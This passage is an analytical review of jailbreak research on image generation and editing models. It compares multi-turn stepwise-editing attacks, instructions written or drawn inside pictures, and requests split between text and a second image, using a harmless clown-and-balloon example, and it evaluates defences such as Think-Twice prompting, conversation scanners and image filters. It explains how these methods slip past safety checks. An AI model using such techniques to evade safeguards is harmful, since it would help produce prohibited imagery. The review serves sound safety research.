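Neither commercial model ever declined an image request in words. Every refusal Lee and colleagues recorded was an error message or an empty result, which they think may come from extra filters around image generation. If so, the estimated fall in refusals would mean that the four-turn sequences set off these filters less often, and it would be weak evidence about whether a chat model becomes more willing to comply as a conversation goes on.

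### What each turn received

In their general definition of a multi-turn task, Lee and colleagues give the model the full history of messages and pictures, but they describe the four-turn edit as using only the previous picture and the new instruction. They don't specify which setup they ran, or what happened if the system refused an intermediate step.

If each turn received only the last picture, the test doesn't show whether a conversation-level check would have helped, because there was no conversation to check. The model would also have had more trouble interpreting "what belongs on the end" without the earlier message about the string. Sending the complete history could therefore have raised or lowered the success rate. The GPT-5 tests used the developer interface, so they don't show what ChatGPT would have done with the same messages.

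### Weak editing can look like safety

OmniGen2's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 55.8% for direct requests to 17.4% when the same requests took four turns. Its multi-turn rate is much lower than GPT-5's, even though Lee and colleagues found no working safety filter in any of the open models. They suspect that open models often misunderstand complex instructions and produce something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

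Errors can also build up over a sequence. If an editor carries out each instruction correctly 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all three edits only $0.7^3$, or 34%, of the time. If it leaves out the string in turn three, it can't attach a balloon to it in turn four. All eight open models that supported four-turn editing had a lower ASR with it than with direct requests, by between 7 and 38 points. BAGEL had the smallest drop and, at 60.2%, the highest four-turn ASR of any commercial or open model tested.

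Some commercial results probably have the same problem. In the study of unsafe combinations, GPT-image-2 often failed to get both concepts into an edited picture. Spreading a request over several turns reduces refusals, but it also gives the model more chances to spoil the picture. UniSAFE measures the net effect, so refusals could have fallen by more than the modest gain on GPT-5 suggests. That gain could also grow without any change in the safeguards if OpenAI's models become better at editing.

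The risk ratings partly separate caution from inability, because a refusal scores 0 and a harmless picture scores 1. But the published averages make the two hard to tell apart. A model that refuses half of its requests and draws a moderately harmful picture for the rest averages 1.0, and so does a model that never refuses but always fails to draw what was asked. A score of 1 also covers both trying and failing to draw the balloon and deliberately drawing the clown without one.

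Lee and colleagues introduced a *self-awareness score* to deal with this. They ask each model whether its own output is unsafe and measure how often its answer matches the outside judge's verdict. The score could reveal a model that can recognise harmful images but produces them anyway, but it doesn't measure whether the model can edit. The judges rated about 83% of OmniGen2's four-turn results as harmless, so a model that called all of them safe would score about 83% without recognising any harm. The best-performing models scored around 60%, and GPT-5's score was low even though its outputs had the lowest average risk.

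They also argue that better image models are less safe, citing a correlation of 0.53 between a general image-generation score and the ASR. Yet the correlation across the four models in the accompanying table is about −0.28. The models' ASRs are also averaged over different sets of tasks, and UniWorld-V1's average is lower partly because it includes the combination task, which the other three don't support. A direct test would have the same model make equally complicated edits towards harmless targets and count how often it succeeded.

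The judges also disagreed most about the weaker editors. For SEED-X, another open model, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 2.2% of the four-turn results as harmful, while GPT-5 Nano rated 39.0%. The comparison with human ratings covered only GPT-5, Gemini and the Qwen models, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate on SEED-X. A half-finished picture may be harder to classify than a clear success or a refusal.

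### Why other studies found larger gains

Other comparisons between one turn and several show much larger gaps, except for *The Plot Twist*, which is also the only other study in the table below that put the same material into one message and into several turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) tested text models with an automated attack that revises its approach after each reply.

| Study and system | One turn | Several turns | Gap in points | What else differed |
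|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% | 4.9 | How the content was divided between text and pictures |
| Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% | 9.9 | The same |
| Guo and colleagues, Janus-Pro | 85.0% | 94.6% | 9.6 | Little, but the harmful output was text |
| Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT | 18.7% | 48.0% | 29.3 | The attack method |
| *AutoAdv*, text | 35% | 86% | 51 | The number of chances to adapt |
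| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0% | 62.3% | 62.3 | Requests that had worked directly were removed |

The gaps between multi-turn and single-turn attacks are smallest in studies where researchers changed the least besides the number of turns. This suggests that much of the multi-turn advantage in the other studies comes from something other than the number of turns.

*Seed selection*, here discarding targets that work when requested directly, probably explains a large part of the Chain-of-Jailbreak gap. Of 1,000 targets like those in UniSAFE, GPT-5 would draw 264 when asked directly and 313 over four turns. A study that discarded the 264 would have 736 targets left and a direct success rate of 0%. Its four-turn success rate would be 7% (49 of 736) if every target that worked directly also worked over four turns, and 43% (313 of 736) if none of them did. Across all 1,000 targets, the net gain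 would still be 4.9 points.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. An attacker whose direct request has just failed cares about the conditional rate, while a company that wants to know whether conversations increase its overall risk needs the net gain. Lee and colleagues could provide both by reporting how many targets were attacked successfully in each version alone, in both, and in neither.

They also made their direct requests fairly easy to accept by placing each unsafe trigger in a plausible scene, because a simple filter would often block a blunt demand. A direct request for the clown might mention the birthday cake and the singing children before the balloon. This raises the success rate of direct requests, so spreading a request over several turns can add less. Wang and colleagues did the opposite by keeping only requests that four services had refused.

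Selection can also favour the multi-turn side. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attacks on text models. The team kept a new attack only if it passed a set success rate across several models and judges, and had a language model rewrite promising ones that fell short. The collection achieved an ASR up to 54 points higher than the next best. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but comparing these attacks with ordinary single-turn requests would mean comparing prompts selected for success with unselected ones.

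*The number of tries* matters as much. If five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed

$$1 - (1-0.35)^5 \approx 88\%$$

of the time, which is slightly above the 86% that *AutoAdv* reached over five turns. Repeated tries at one request are unlikely to be independent, so the conversation may still have helped. But the two published rates can't show how much came from the conversation and how much from having more chances.

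UniSAFE tries each version of a request once, though a four-turn attempt uses four messages. An attacker who starts with the direct request could use three more messages to repeat or reword it. To match the four-turn result, these retries would need to succeed on only about 7% of the targets for which the direct request failed on GPT-5, or 18% on Gemini. This seems achievable when the first attempt produced a harmless image, since the next image may be different. It would be harder after a refusal. In Chain-of-Jailbreak, adding an appeal for pity to the refused requests worked on at most 2% of them.

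### What remains when budgets are equal

In MT-JailBench, released in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect the measured success of multi-turn attacks on text models. They tested five attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the generous setting, each attack could use its original design and up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the limited setting, each had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't start again. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded.

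The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack lost 35 points when it had fewer tries and another 35 when the judging became stricter. Foot-In-The-Door, which tries to build on small acts of compliance, lost little with fewer tries but almost all of its apparent success under the stricter judging. Crescendo went from last place to second. With 159 requests, its seven-point gap behind X-Teaming could be due to chance.

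The attacks differed widely in effectiveness even under equal conditions. In the strictest comparison, Crescendo scored 67.3% on GPT-4o, X-Teaming 59.8%, and Foot-In-The-Door 17.6%. So the way an attacker uses the conversation matters, at least for text. But the comparison included no single-turn attack, so it can't show how much of Crescendo's 67.3% a well-worded single message would have achieved.

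Crescendo and X-Teaming generate each message in response to the model's previous reply, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of other attacks, success fell substantially. Changing the rules for rewording and retrying had smaller effects. An attack that combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

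This is a good reason to think that UniSAFE underestimates what a live attacker could achieve. Its sequences don't change if the assistant draws the clown without a string or refuses a step, but a live attacker would notice and ask again. We can't work out from the text results how many points this would add for pictures. An adaptive attacker could also repair failed edits, which might matter more for OmniGen2 than avoiding refusals, since OmniGen2 doesn't refuse.

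Comparisons between human and automated attacks mix the effect of adapting the attack with the effect of the attacker's skill. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, against defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. These people were experts who could revise their messages by hand. A fairer comparison would give the same experts the same amount of time to write single-message attacks.

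Judging criteria can change the measured success rate by more than any effect UniSAFE attributes to turns. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested an adaptive attack on six text models with seven harmful goals. The attack succeeded between 97.6% and 100% of the time when an answer needed only one critical piece of usable detail to count as a success. When the answer had to give complete, real and usable detail, the rate fell to between 66.7% and 78.6%. The equivalent for images would be deciding whether a partial match, such as a clown beside a vaguely pink balloon, counts as a success.

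Shen and colleagues also limited how far their attack could progress. When it had to stop after testing the model's boundaries or looking for contradictions in its answers, the lenient rate stayed between 29% and 36%. The rate reached 97.6% when the attack could continue to reframing the request and extracting the answer. The later stages mattered, but stopping early removed both turns and techniques, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. It also covered only seven goals, a narrow sample of requests.

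The choice of judge probably explains less of the difference between the image studies. Wang and colleagues' human and model judges gave similar overall rates, and UniSAFE found a modest gain on GPT-5 with each of its judges. The systems differed more, since Wang and colleagues tested a 2024 pipeline that redrew every picture from text, while Lee and colleagues tested newer models that could edit an existing picture. Between the two studies, OpenAI also introduced new safeguards with 4o image generation. Nobody has run both sets of requests on one system, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better protection and how much from the choice of requests.

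Single-prompt attacks can also adapt. The attack in *TYPO* uses only single prompts but learns from its failures, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-Image-2. A fixed single request may therefore be a weak baseline for an adaptive attacker. Even if an adaptive multi-turn attack far outperformed UniSAFE's prepared sequences, its advantage might come from feedback rather than from the accumulated conversation.

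## Do safety checks examine the picture being edited as well as the instruction?

By the later turns of a stepwise editing attack, the current picture already contains most of what the user has asked for. A safety check on only the latest instruction, such as "make the balloon red", therefore misses most of the content of the resulting picture.

Lee and colleagues designed UniSAFE's single edits around this gap. Each removes the forbidden element from a scene, then uses a harmless-sounding instruction to put it back. When such an edit succeeds, we can't tell why the check failed. It may never have received the picture, may have misread it, or may have assessed the picture and the words separately. Three 2026 studies, all using a single message, help distinguish these explanations.

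### The same instructions with different pictures

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how much a service's decision depends on the picture and how much on the wording. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, uses 660 images from an existing labelled collection. Each of 11 risk categories has 30 safe and 30 unsafe images, half made by people and half by AI. To get clear cases, they chose the safe images that OpenAI's moderation tool scored lowest and the unsafe images it scored highest.

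They paired every image with the same nine instructions, which gave 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were *neutral* (improve the quality, adjust the brightness, crop the picture). Three were *risk-reducing*, such as blurring sensitive details. The other three had *unsafe intent*, such as making unsafe content more prominent. None of the instructions is specific to one picture, so any difference in how a service treats safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

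The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit through their developer interfaces. They also ran an open version of the Qwen model on their own machines, which never refused a request. The table shows the share of requests that each commercial service blocked. Alibaba's service gave no explicit refusals, so its figures count persistent errors that appeared to be blocks.

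| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

On Gemini and GPT, the instruction affected refusals about five times as much as the picture did. With a safe picture, switching from a neutral instruction to one with unsafe intent raised refusals by about 75 points. With a neutral instruction, switching from a safe picture to an unsafe one raised them by about 15 points. When the instruction had unsafe intent, the picture made almost no difference.

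Yang and colleagues conclude that the intent in the text overrides the risk in the picture. The near-zero difference between safe and unsafe pictures under unsafe intent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a service should refuse to add unsafe content to any picture. But a request to make unsafe content more prominent makes sense only if the picture already contains some, so a check that compared the request with the picture should have been stricter with the unsafe pictures. GPT allowed 33% of these requests but refused every request to add unsafe elements. A moderation tool gave both wordings the same score, and Yang and colleagues suspect that single words triggered the refusals.

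Alibaba's service did the opposite of the other two, blocking about 2% of requests with safe pictures and about 12% of those with unsafe ones, almost regardless of the instruction. These figures fit a filter that examines the picture and largely ignores the words, although Yang and colleagues, who reported them, interpret them as basic text filtering. Sexual images account for nearly half of the service's blocks on unsafe pictures.

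### Blind to the picture, or willing to edit it?

A service that brightens a violent picture may have detected the violence and allowed the edit on the grounds that it adds no harm. Yang and colleagues accept that the right response is debatable. Some of the pictures they label "unsafe" may not break any current rule, since the categories come from a 2022 OpenAI policy and include politicians, protests and medical treatment.

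The services can take the picture into account. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%, respectively. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to classifiers for sexual images, which companies have used for more than a decade. In the hate category, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. Outside the sexual category, the published averages imply that GPT refused at most 16% of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures, and Gemini at most 18%.

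A control test with 200 everyday photographs suggests that the main comparison understates the effect of the picture. For neutral and risk-reducing edits together, the refusal rates were:

| Service | Everyday photographs | Safe pictures on risky themes | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.6% | 10.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT | 0.7% | 7.0% | 21.5% |

Yang and colleagues report 14.0% and 11.5% for the middle column, but those averages include risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures. A risky theme caused some refusals even when the picture was safe.

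Gemini and GPT did examine the pictures, but they seem to have assessed them separately from the instructions. When a picture was unsafe, they refused requests to hide the harmful content almost as often as requests to brighten or sharpen it. A check that predicted the edit's result would treat blurring a wound very differently from sharpening it. About one in five users who tried to make an unsafe picture safer got a refusal.

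A check that receives both the picture and the instruction may still combine them badly. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the unsafe pictures an average score of 0.326 on their own, but only 0.195 when the same pictures came with a neutral instruction. If a service blocked everything above a fixed score, adding a neutral instruction could bring an unsafe picture below the limit. Yang and colleagues don't report whether any of the services they tested uses this tool.

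The results also suggest that output checks miss some unsafe pictures. When a service allowed a neutral edit to an unsafe picture, the picture it returned was probably still unsafe, so any output check must have let it through as well. An attacker who already has a borderline picture could therefore often improve it with ordinary requests for better quality. However, Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the service returned a picture, not what the picture showed.

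None of their neutral instructions turns an acceptable picture into a forbidden one, the most important step in stepwise editing. Researchers could test this step by giving the same harmless-sounding instruction with two acceptable pictures, only one of which the edit would make forbidden. An instruction to swap the clown and the child is one example.

### Instructions inside the picture

In the Vision-Centric Jailbreak Attack, the user sends one image with no separate text. Marks and writing on the image show what to change. For example, a user could circle the clown's empty hand and write that it should hold a red balloon. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, first released in February 2026, tests this attack on its benchmark, IESBench, which has 1,054 images covering 15 categories of harm.

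The headline success rates are 80.9% for Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% for GPT Image 1.5 (70.3% in the detailed results). These rates count any request the service didn't refuse as a success, even if the picture was harmless or the edit failed. The study's "high-risk ratio" is closer to the ASR in most of the other studies. It counts only edits that followed the instruction and that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm. By that measure, the attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 52.0% on GPT Image 1.5.

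The researchers also gave the same instructions as ordinary text for a fifth of the cases, about 200:

| Model | Not refused: text | Not refused: inside the picture | Harmful edit: text | Harmful edit: inside the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

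Moving the instruction into the picture helped the attacker on the two services that often refused text requests. It did not help on the other two, which accepted most of the text requests and sometimes failed to follow the marks. With so few cases, the 12-point gain on GPT Image 1.5 is only a little larger than chance could produce. That model also made a harmful edit for 42% of the text requests, where any text filter could read the instruction, so much of its failure had nothing to do with hiding the instruction.

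The judge's verdicts look reasonable overall, even though its instructions were to consider raising the harm score for categories that affect groups or the public, which could have inflated the results. On a sample of 5% of the edited pictures, human evaluators classified 75.1% as harmful edits and Gemini 3 Pro classified 75.0%.

It is less certain that those edits broke the companies' rules, because the benchmark's categories include doctored price tags and ordinary pictures made disgusting. GPT Image 1.5 did worst on this kind of material, making harmful edits in 86.8% of cases involving disgusting or frightening imagery and 85.7% of cases involving commercial documents, compared with 20.0% of sexual cases.

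In this attack, a single image contains the whole request, so a safety check wouldn't have to combine separate inputs to catch it, but it would have to treat the picture as a possible instruction. The study's proposed defence does this by having the model reason in words about the likely result before it edits.

### Splitting one request between text and a second image

*When the Editing Intent Is Split*, from October 2026, divides the request further. The user sends a picture to edit, a short text that only identifies part of it, and a second image that indicates the change. For the clown service, the text might mention only the clown's raised hand, while the second image shows that a red balloon should be added.

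The benchmark has 766 cases in ten categories of harm. Three people checked that the text and the second image were each incomplete and that together they conveyed the intended edit. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and it agreed well with human annotators on 350 edited pictures. The study uses the same two measures as *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* and compares three ways of making each request:

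| Model | Not refused: text | Not refused: inside the picture | Not refused: split | Harmful edit: text | Harmful edit: inside the picture | Harmful edit: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 18.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 40.4% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 55.5% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 48.2% | 74.6% | 91.4% | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% |

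Most of the rise in harmful edits came from moving the instruction out of the text. On GPT Image 2, this added 39 percentage points, and splitting the request added another 7. On Seedream and Qwen, splitting added less than one point. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because 13 of the 16 published percentages for the two unsplit versions don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 766. They may come from repeated runs or a different set of cases.

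The researchers then used 100 cases on GPT Image 2 to separate the effect of splitting a request from the effect of using symbols instead of words:

| Form of the request | Not refused | Valid edit | Harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the picture, as writing | 42% | 30% | 27% |
| All in the picture, as symbols | 61% | 18% | 8% |
| Split, with writing in the second image | 47% | 37% | 29% |
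| Split, with symbols in the second image | 57% | 55% | 54% |

Splitting the request raised harmful edits by 46 points with symbols but only 2 points with writing, and the researchers regard this interaction as the central mechanism of their attack. With symbols, the service accepted 57% of split requests and 61% of unsplit ones, but splitting raised the share of valid edits from 18% to 55%. Splitting therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the symbols easier for the model to follow, rather than by getting more requests past the safeguards. Replacing writing with symbols did increase acceptance, by 19 points for unsplit requests and 10 for split ones, though the smaller difference could be chance.

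The second image also conveyed more of the request than the researchers intended. When they left out the text, GPT Image 2 still made a harmful edit in 51.6% of cases. A check that correctly interpreted the second image could therefore have stopped many of the attacks from that image alone. When they left out the second image instead, refusals fell from 31.7% to 4.2%, so GPT Image 2's safeguards had evidently been responding to the images, but not often enough.

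The rate of harmful edits varied widely by type of harm. The published percentages imply that 482 of the 766 cases involve misinformation, altered records or disturbing imagery, and GPT Image 2 made harmful edits in 83% of these. For the other 284, which include violence, sexual images and hate, the rate was 27%. Altered records, like the balloon permit, are hard to recognise from the finished picture alone. Disturbing imagery is visible in the finished picture, but a company may permit it.

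Tests also suggest that separate safety filters have difficulty understanding pictures. One filter extracted any writing from the images and checked it together with the user's text. It rejected 78.2% of requests when the instruction was written in the picture, but only 4.1% of the split requests with symbols. Another filter, which had a model interpret all the images before judging the request, rejected 70.0% and 65.0% respectively. A stricter method had the editing model's own language component spell out what would change, how, and with what result. It rejected 93.1% of the harmful split requests, but accepted only 11 of 100 harmless ones. With a looser rule, it rejected 66.8% of the harmful requests and accepted 60 of the harmless ones. Judging the whole edit is therefore possible, but this method still blocked many ordinary edits.

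None of the three studies tested the combined analysis of pictures and prompts that OpenAI described for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. OpenAI reports no separate safety results for edits. It groups "image-based requests" with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other material. In that mixed category, the two 2.5 models let through a violating picture for 1.64% and 1.53% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, already lists a card for Images 2.6.

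### Could one bad judgement explain a multi-turn success?

All three studies used single requests, so the attacker had no earlier compliance to build on and no long history to hide anything in. The failures must have come from how the services handled one message and its images. Some failures that seem to result from a long conversation may have the same cause. If the balloon user succeeds at turn three, the check may simply have misjudged one picture and a four-word instruction. The UniSAFE results fit this explanation, since four turns gained only a little on both commercial models, and a single edit achieved more than half of that gain.

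The single-turn studies can't show how often this happens or whether a model becomes more willing to comply as a conversation continues. They also supplied the starting pictures, whereas an attacker without a suitable picture has to get one from the service or elsewhere.

Researchers could separate the two causes by replaying the last step of successful attacks. They would save the clown with the white balloon, upload it to a new conversation and send only "make the balloon red". If this worked as often as the full conversation, the earlier turns would have contributed only the picture. If it worked less often, the history might have helped, but the service might also check uploaded pictures more strictly than pictures it generated. Uploading the same picture again at the end of the original conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

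## Which defences have been tested, and how well do they work?

A service that checks the picture and the instruction separately can't detect that "make the balloon red" will put a red balloon in a clown's hand. Researchers have tried to address this with defences that act before the assistant draws the picture, while it assembles the conversation, or after the picture is finished. Few measured how often their defence also blocked harmless requests.

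### Asking the assistant to predict the picture

Wang and colleagues proposed *Think-Twice prompting* as a defence against their own attack, Chain-of-Jailbreak. It instructs the assistant to describe the picture it is about to make, decide whether making it is safe, or do both. At the third turn of the balloon conversation, the assistant would have to write something like "a clown in a park holding a red balloon" before drawing it. This description would put the whole forbidden request in one sentence, even if its parts came from different turns.

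To test the idea, they took 40 edit sequences that had succeeded on all four services and ran them again with each instruction. The table shows the share that no longer worked:

| Instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Judge whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Describe it and judge it | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

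Description alone stopped only one of the 80 conversations on OpenAI's services, so those assistants could apparently describe the forbidden content and then draw it anyway. Nearly all of the protection came from the instruction to judge. Adding a description to the judgement stopped only five more conversations out of 160, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues regard the time spent on descriptions as the method's main drawback, and a service could probably leave them out with little loss of safety.

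Image generation is partly random, so some of the 40 sequences might have failed on a second run even without a defence. That could explain part of the result on Gemini, but it can't explain much of the result on OpenAI's services, where almost every sequence worked again when the assistant only had to describe the picture.

The sample is small, so even where the defence stopped 39 of 40 sequences, the true rate could be as low as about 87%. The sequences were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker facing this defence could reword the edits until the assistant judged them safe. Wang and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so an assistant that refused everything would have scored 100%.

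They also had to add the instruction to the end of the user's message, because they couldn't change the services' system prompts. A company would put it in the system prompt, where an attacker could argue against it in later messages.

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* applies a similar idea to models that edit an existing picture. Some of these editors interpret the request with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Before editing begins, the defence prompts this model to judge whether the edited picture would be safe. It reuses the model's earlier processing of the picture and instruction, so it adds only about 3% to the time each edit takes.

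The researchers tested the defence on pictures with the instruction drawn or written inside them. It raised the refusal rate of a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit from 0% to 33% and cut its rate of harmful edits from 90.3% to 61.7%. On two other open models, FLUX.2 and LongCat-Image, the rate of harmful edits fell by about 25 and 23 percentage points. These effects are much smaller than Think-Twice's, but the models were also weaker and the instructions harder to interpret.

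The defence also worked unevenly, letting through 87% of the requests involving violence but only 28% of those that tampered with copyright marks. It let through 53% of the misinformation requests, which is better than its overall rate of 67%, although the researchers suggest that it does worst on fabricated or misleading material because spotting this takes up-to-date knowledge of the world. A lack of such knowledge can't be the main reason it missed so much violence.

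In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, the same method recognised 75% of the attacks. The study doesn't explain why this is so much higher than the 33% it refused in the main test. The method scored 75.7% at telling the two groups apart, where guessing would score 50%. If the model answered only yes or no, this score is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless requests accepted, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. When the model had to answer without first reasoning in words, it caught only about half of the attacks.

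### Checking the assembled conversation

Zhao and colleagues added a conversation-level check, the *Memory Scanner*, to VisionFlow, their simulated assistant. After the memory merges the user's messages, the scanner sends the merged text to OpenAI's moderation model and rejects the current request if the model flags it.

The defence helped only a little. Inception's success rate fell from 32.3% to 27.7% on the first prompt set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the second, and the attack needed one or two more queries on average. If each rate comes from 300 attempts, as seems likely from the rounding, the drop on the first set could be due to chance.

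Zhao and colleagues think the scanner fails because the memory can't reverse the splitting. If an attacker replaces "blood" with pieces such as "red" and "liquid", the image model still gets the right visual cues, but merging the pieces doesn't restore the word "blood" or its full meaning. Similarly, a white face, a red nose and enormous shoes would produce a clown without the word "clown" appearing in the merged text.

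The scanner checks the whole conversation, but it doesn't predict what picture the merged text would produce. A stronger scanner would do that first, as Think-Twice does.

The difference between the two results may also have other causes. Inception reworks any part that the system refuses, so it could adapt to the scanner, while the sequences in the Think-Twice test were fixed. Most of Wang and colleagues' targets were also slogans, and the last edit of a slogan always produces the exact forbidden wording, whereas Inception only has to evoke a scene. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run Inception against an assistant that uses Think-Twice.

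The scanner's performance may also depend on the type of memory. The published results match the tests with a full history, in which the scanner receives a list of fragments. A running summary might turn the white face and the red nose back into "a clown", which would give the scanner more to detect. Zhao and colleagues designed the scanner to work with summaries but report no separate results for them.

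They also tested a detector based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 400 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 400 equally likely words each time. Inception cuts sentences into pieces, so the recombined text should be less fluent and its perplexity higher.

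The detector failed to distinguish attackers from ordinary users. At a threshold of 400, it flagged harmless conversations about as often as harmful ones, or more often. At a threshold of 1,000, it flagged fewer harmless conversations but missed over 80% of the harmful ones.

But Zhao and colleagues simulated the "ordinary users" by cutting up harmless prompts in the same way that Inception cuts up harmful ones. Perplexity measures how broken up a text is, so the two groups were almost bound to get similar scores. Real users tend to write complete instructions such as "make the sky darker", so their conversations may be more fluent than these fragments. The test shows that perplexity doesn't detect harm, but it doesn't measure how many real users the detector would flag.

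### Checking the finished picture

Zhao and colleagues tested Inception against text and image filters. On average, it succeeded 45.3% of the time against a text filter alone (three filters tested), 34.6% against an image filter alone (six filters), and 33.6% against one of each (seven combinations).

These averages aren't directly comparable because the strongest image filter, LlavaGuard, appears only in the image-only tests. If we compare each combination with its own image filter, the image-only average is 36.6%, and adding a text filter gained three points instead of one. This gain is uncertain, because one combination did almost eight points worse than its image filter alone. An extra filter shouldn't normally have that effect, so gaps of this size may be noise.

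The choice of image filter made a much bigger difference. Inception succeeded 41.3% of the time against LlamaGuard and 22.7% against LlavaGuard, though both filters are built on vision-language models. LlavaGuard on its own did better than any of the seven combinations.

Zhao and colleagues also tried having a model write a caption for the finished picture and sending the caption to a text moderator. They expected this to help because text moderators are generally better than image moderators. The table compares it with the other defences, with OpenAI's moderation models doing the checking in every case:

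| Checks in place | Inception's ASR, first prompt set | Inception's ASR, second prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | not reported | 47.3% |
| Image only | not reported | 30.7% |
| Text and caption | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| Text and image | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Text, image and caption | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Text, image and Memory Scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |

The caption check worked poorly in place of the image check but helped when added to it. A caption leaves out much of what is in the picture, and the text moderator can't flag what the caption omits. Using both checks gives the system another chance to catch a picture that the image check has missed. Zhao and colleagues call the Memory Scanner their most effective defence, but adding the caption check worked slightly better on the first set.

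Safety training may make captions less informative. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, found that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL usually left out the explicit details when captioning harmful pictures. They needed a more permissive model to add them. If a captioner describes a violent scene as "two people in a street", the text moderator will approve it.

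In each of these successes, the filters passed a picture that GPT-4o, the judge, then called unsafe. A filter as strict as the judge would have stopped them all. Zhao and colleagues consider GPT-4o unsuitable as a filter because it missed 6.3% of clearly unsafe pictures, but the filters they tested seem to have missed far more. Cost and false refusals are probably bigger obstacles to using it.

Piao and colleagues trained a newer image check, SafeGuard-VL, which receives a written policy along with each picture. The model first learned to describe harmful content in detail, then practised judging pictures against a policy. On UnsafeBench, a collection of labelled images, it had an F1 score of 72.2 out of 100, compared with 43.6 for QwenGuard and 22.7 for Llama Guard. F1 combines how many of the unsafe pictures a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a picture unsafe.

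They also built a test that more closely resembles the last step of a stepwise edit. They used Google's Nano Banana to change only the offending detail in harmful pictures, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. An image check then had to judge both versions under five policies, from very permissive to very strict.

The results were much worse. The best version of SafeGuard-VL in this comparison averaged 49.4, while Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it was trained from, scored 48.7. LlavaGuard scored 44.2. The test has only 62 pairs of pictures, so these gaps could be due to chance. Some of the policies are deliberately odd, but under the two closest to ordinary social norms, SafeGuard-VL scored 72.6 and 35.9. Under the strictest policy, it scored 66, while a check that called every picture unsafe would have scored 74, because 59% of the pictures counted as unsafe. An image check can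 therefore do well on a general collection of harmful pictures and still be unreliable when one small detail determines whether a picture is unsafe.

### Altering the picture instead of refusing it

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler response in *SafeEditor*. Their unified multimodal model, also called SafeEditor, receives a prompt and the finished picture, reasons in text about what is wrong with the picture, and draws a safer version. It repeats these steps until it rates the picture acceptable. For the clown service, it might turn the red balloon yellow and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

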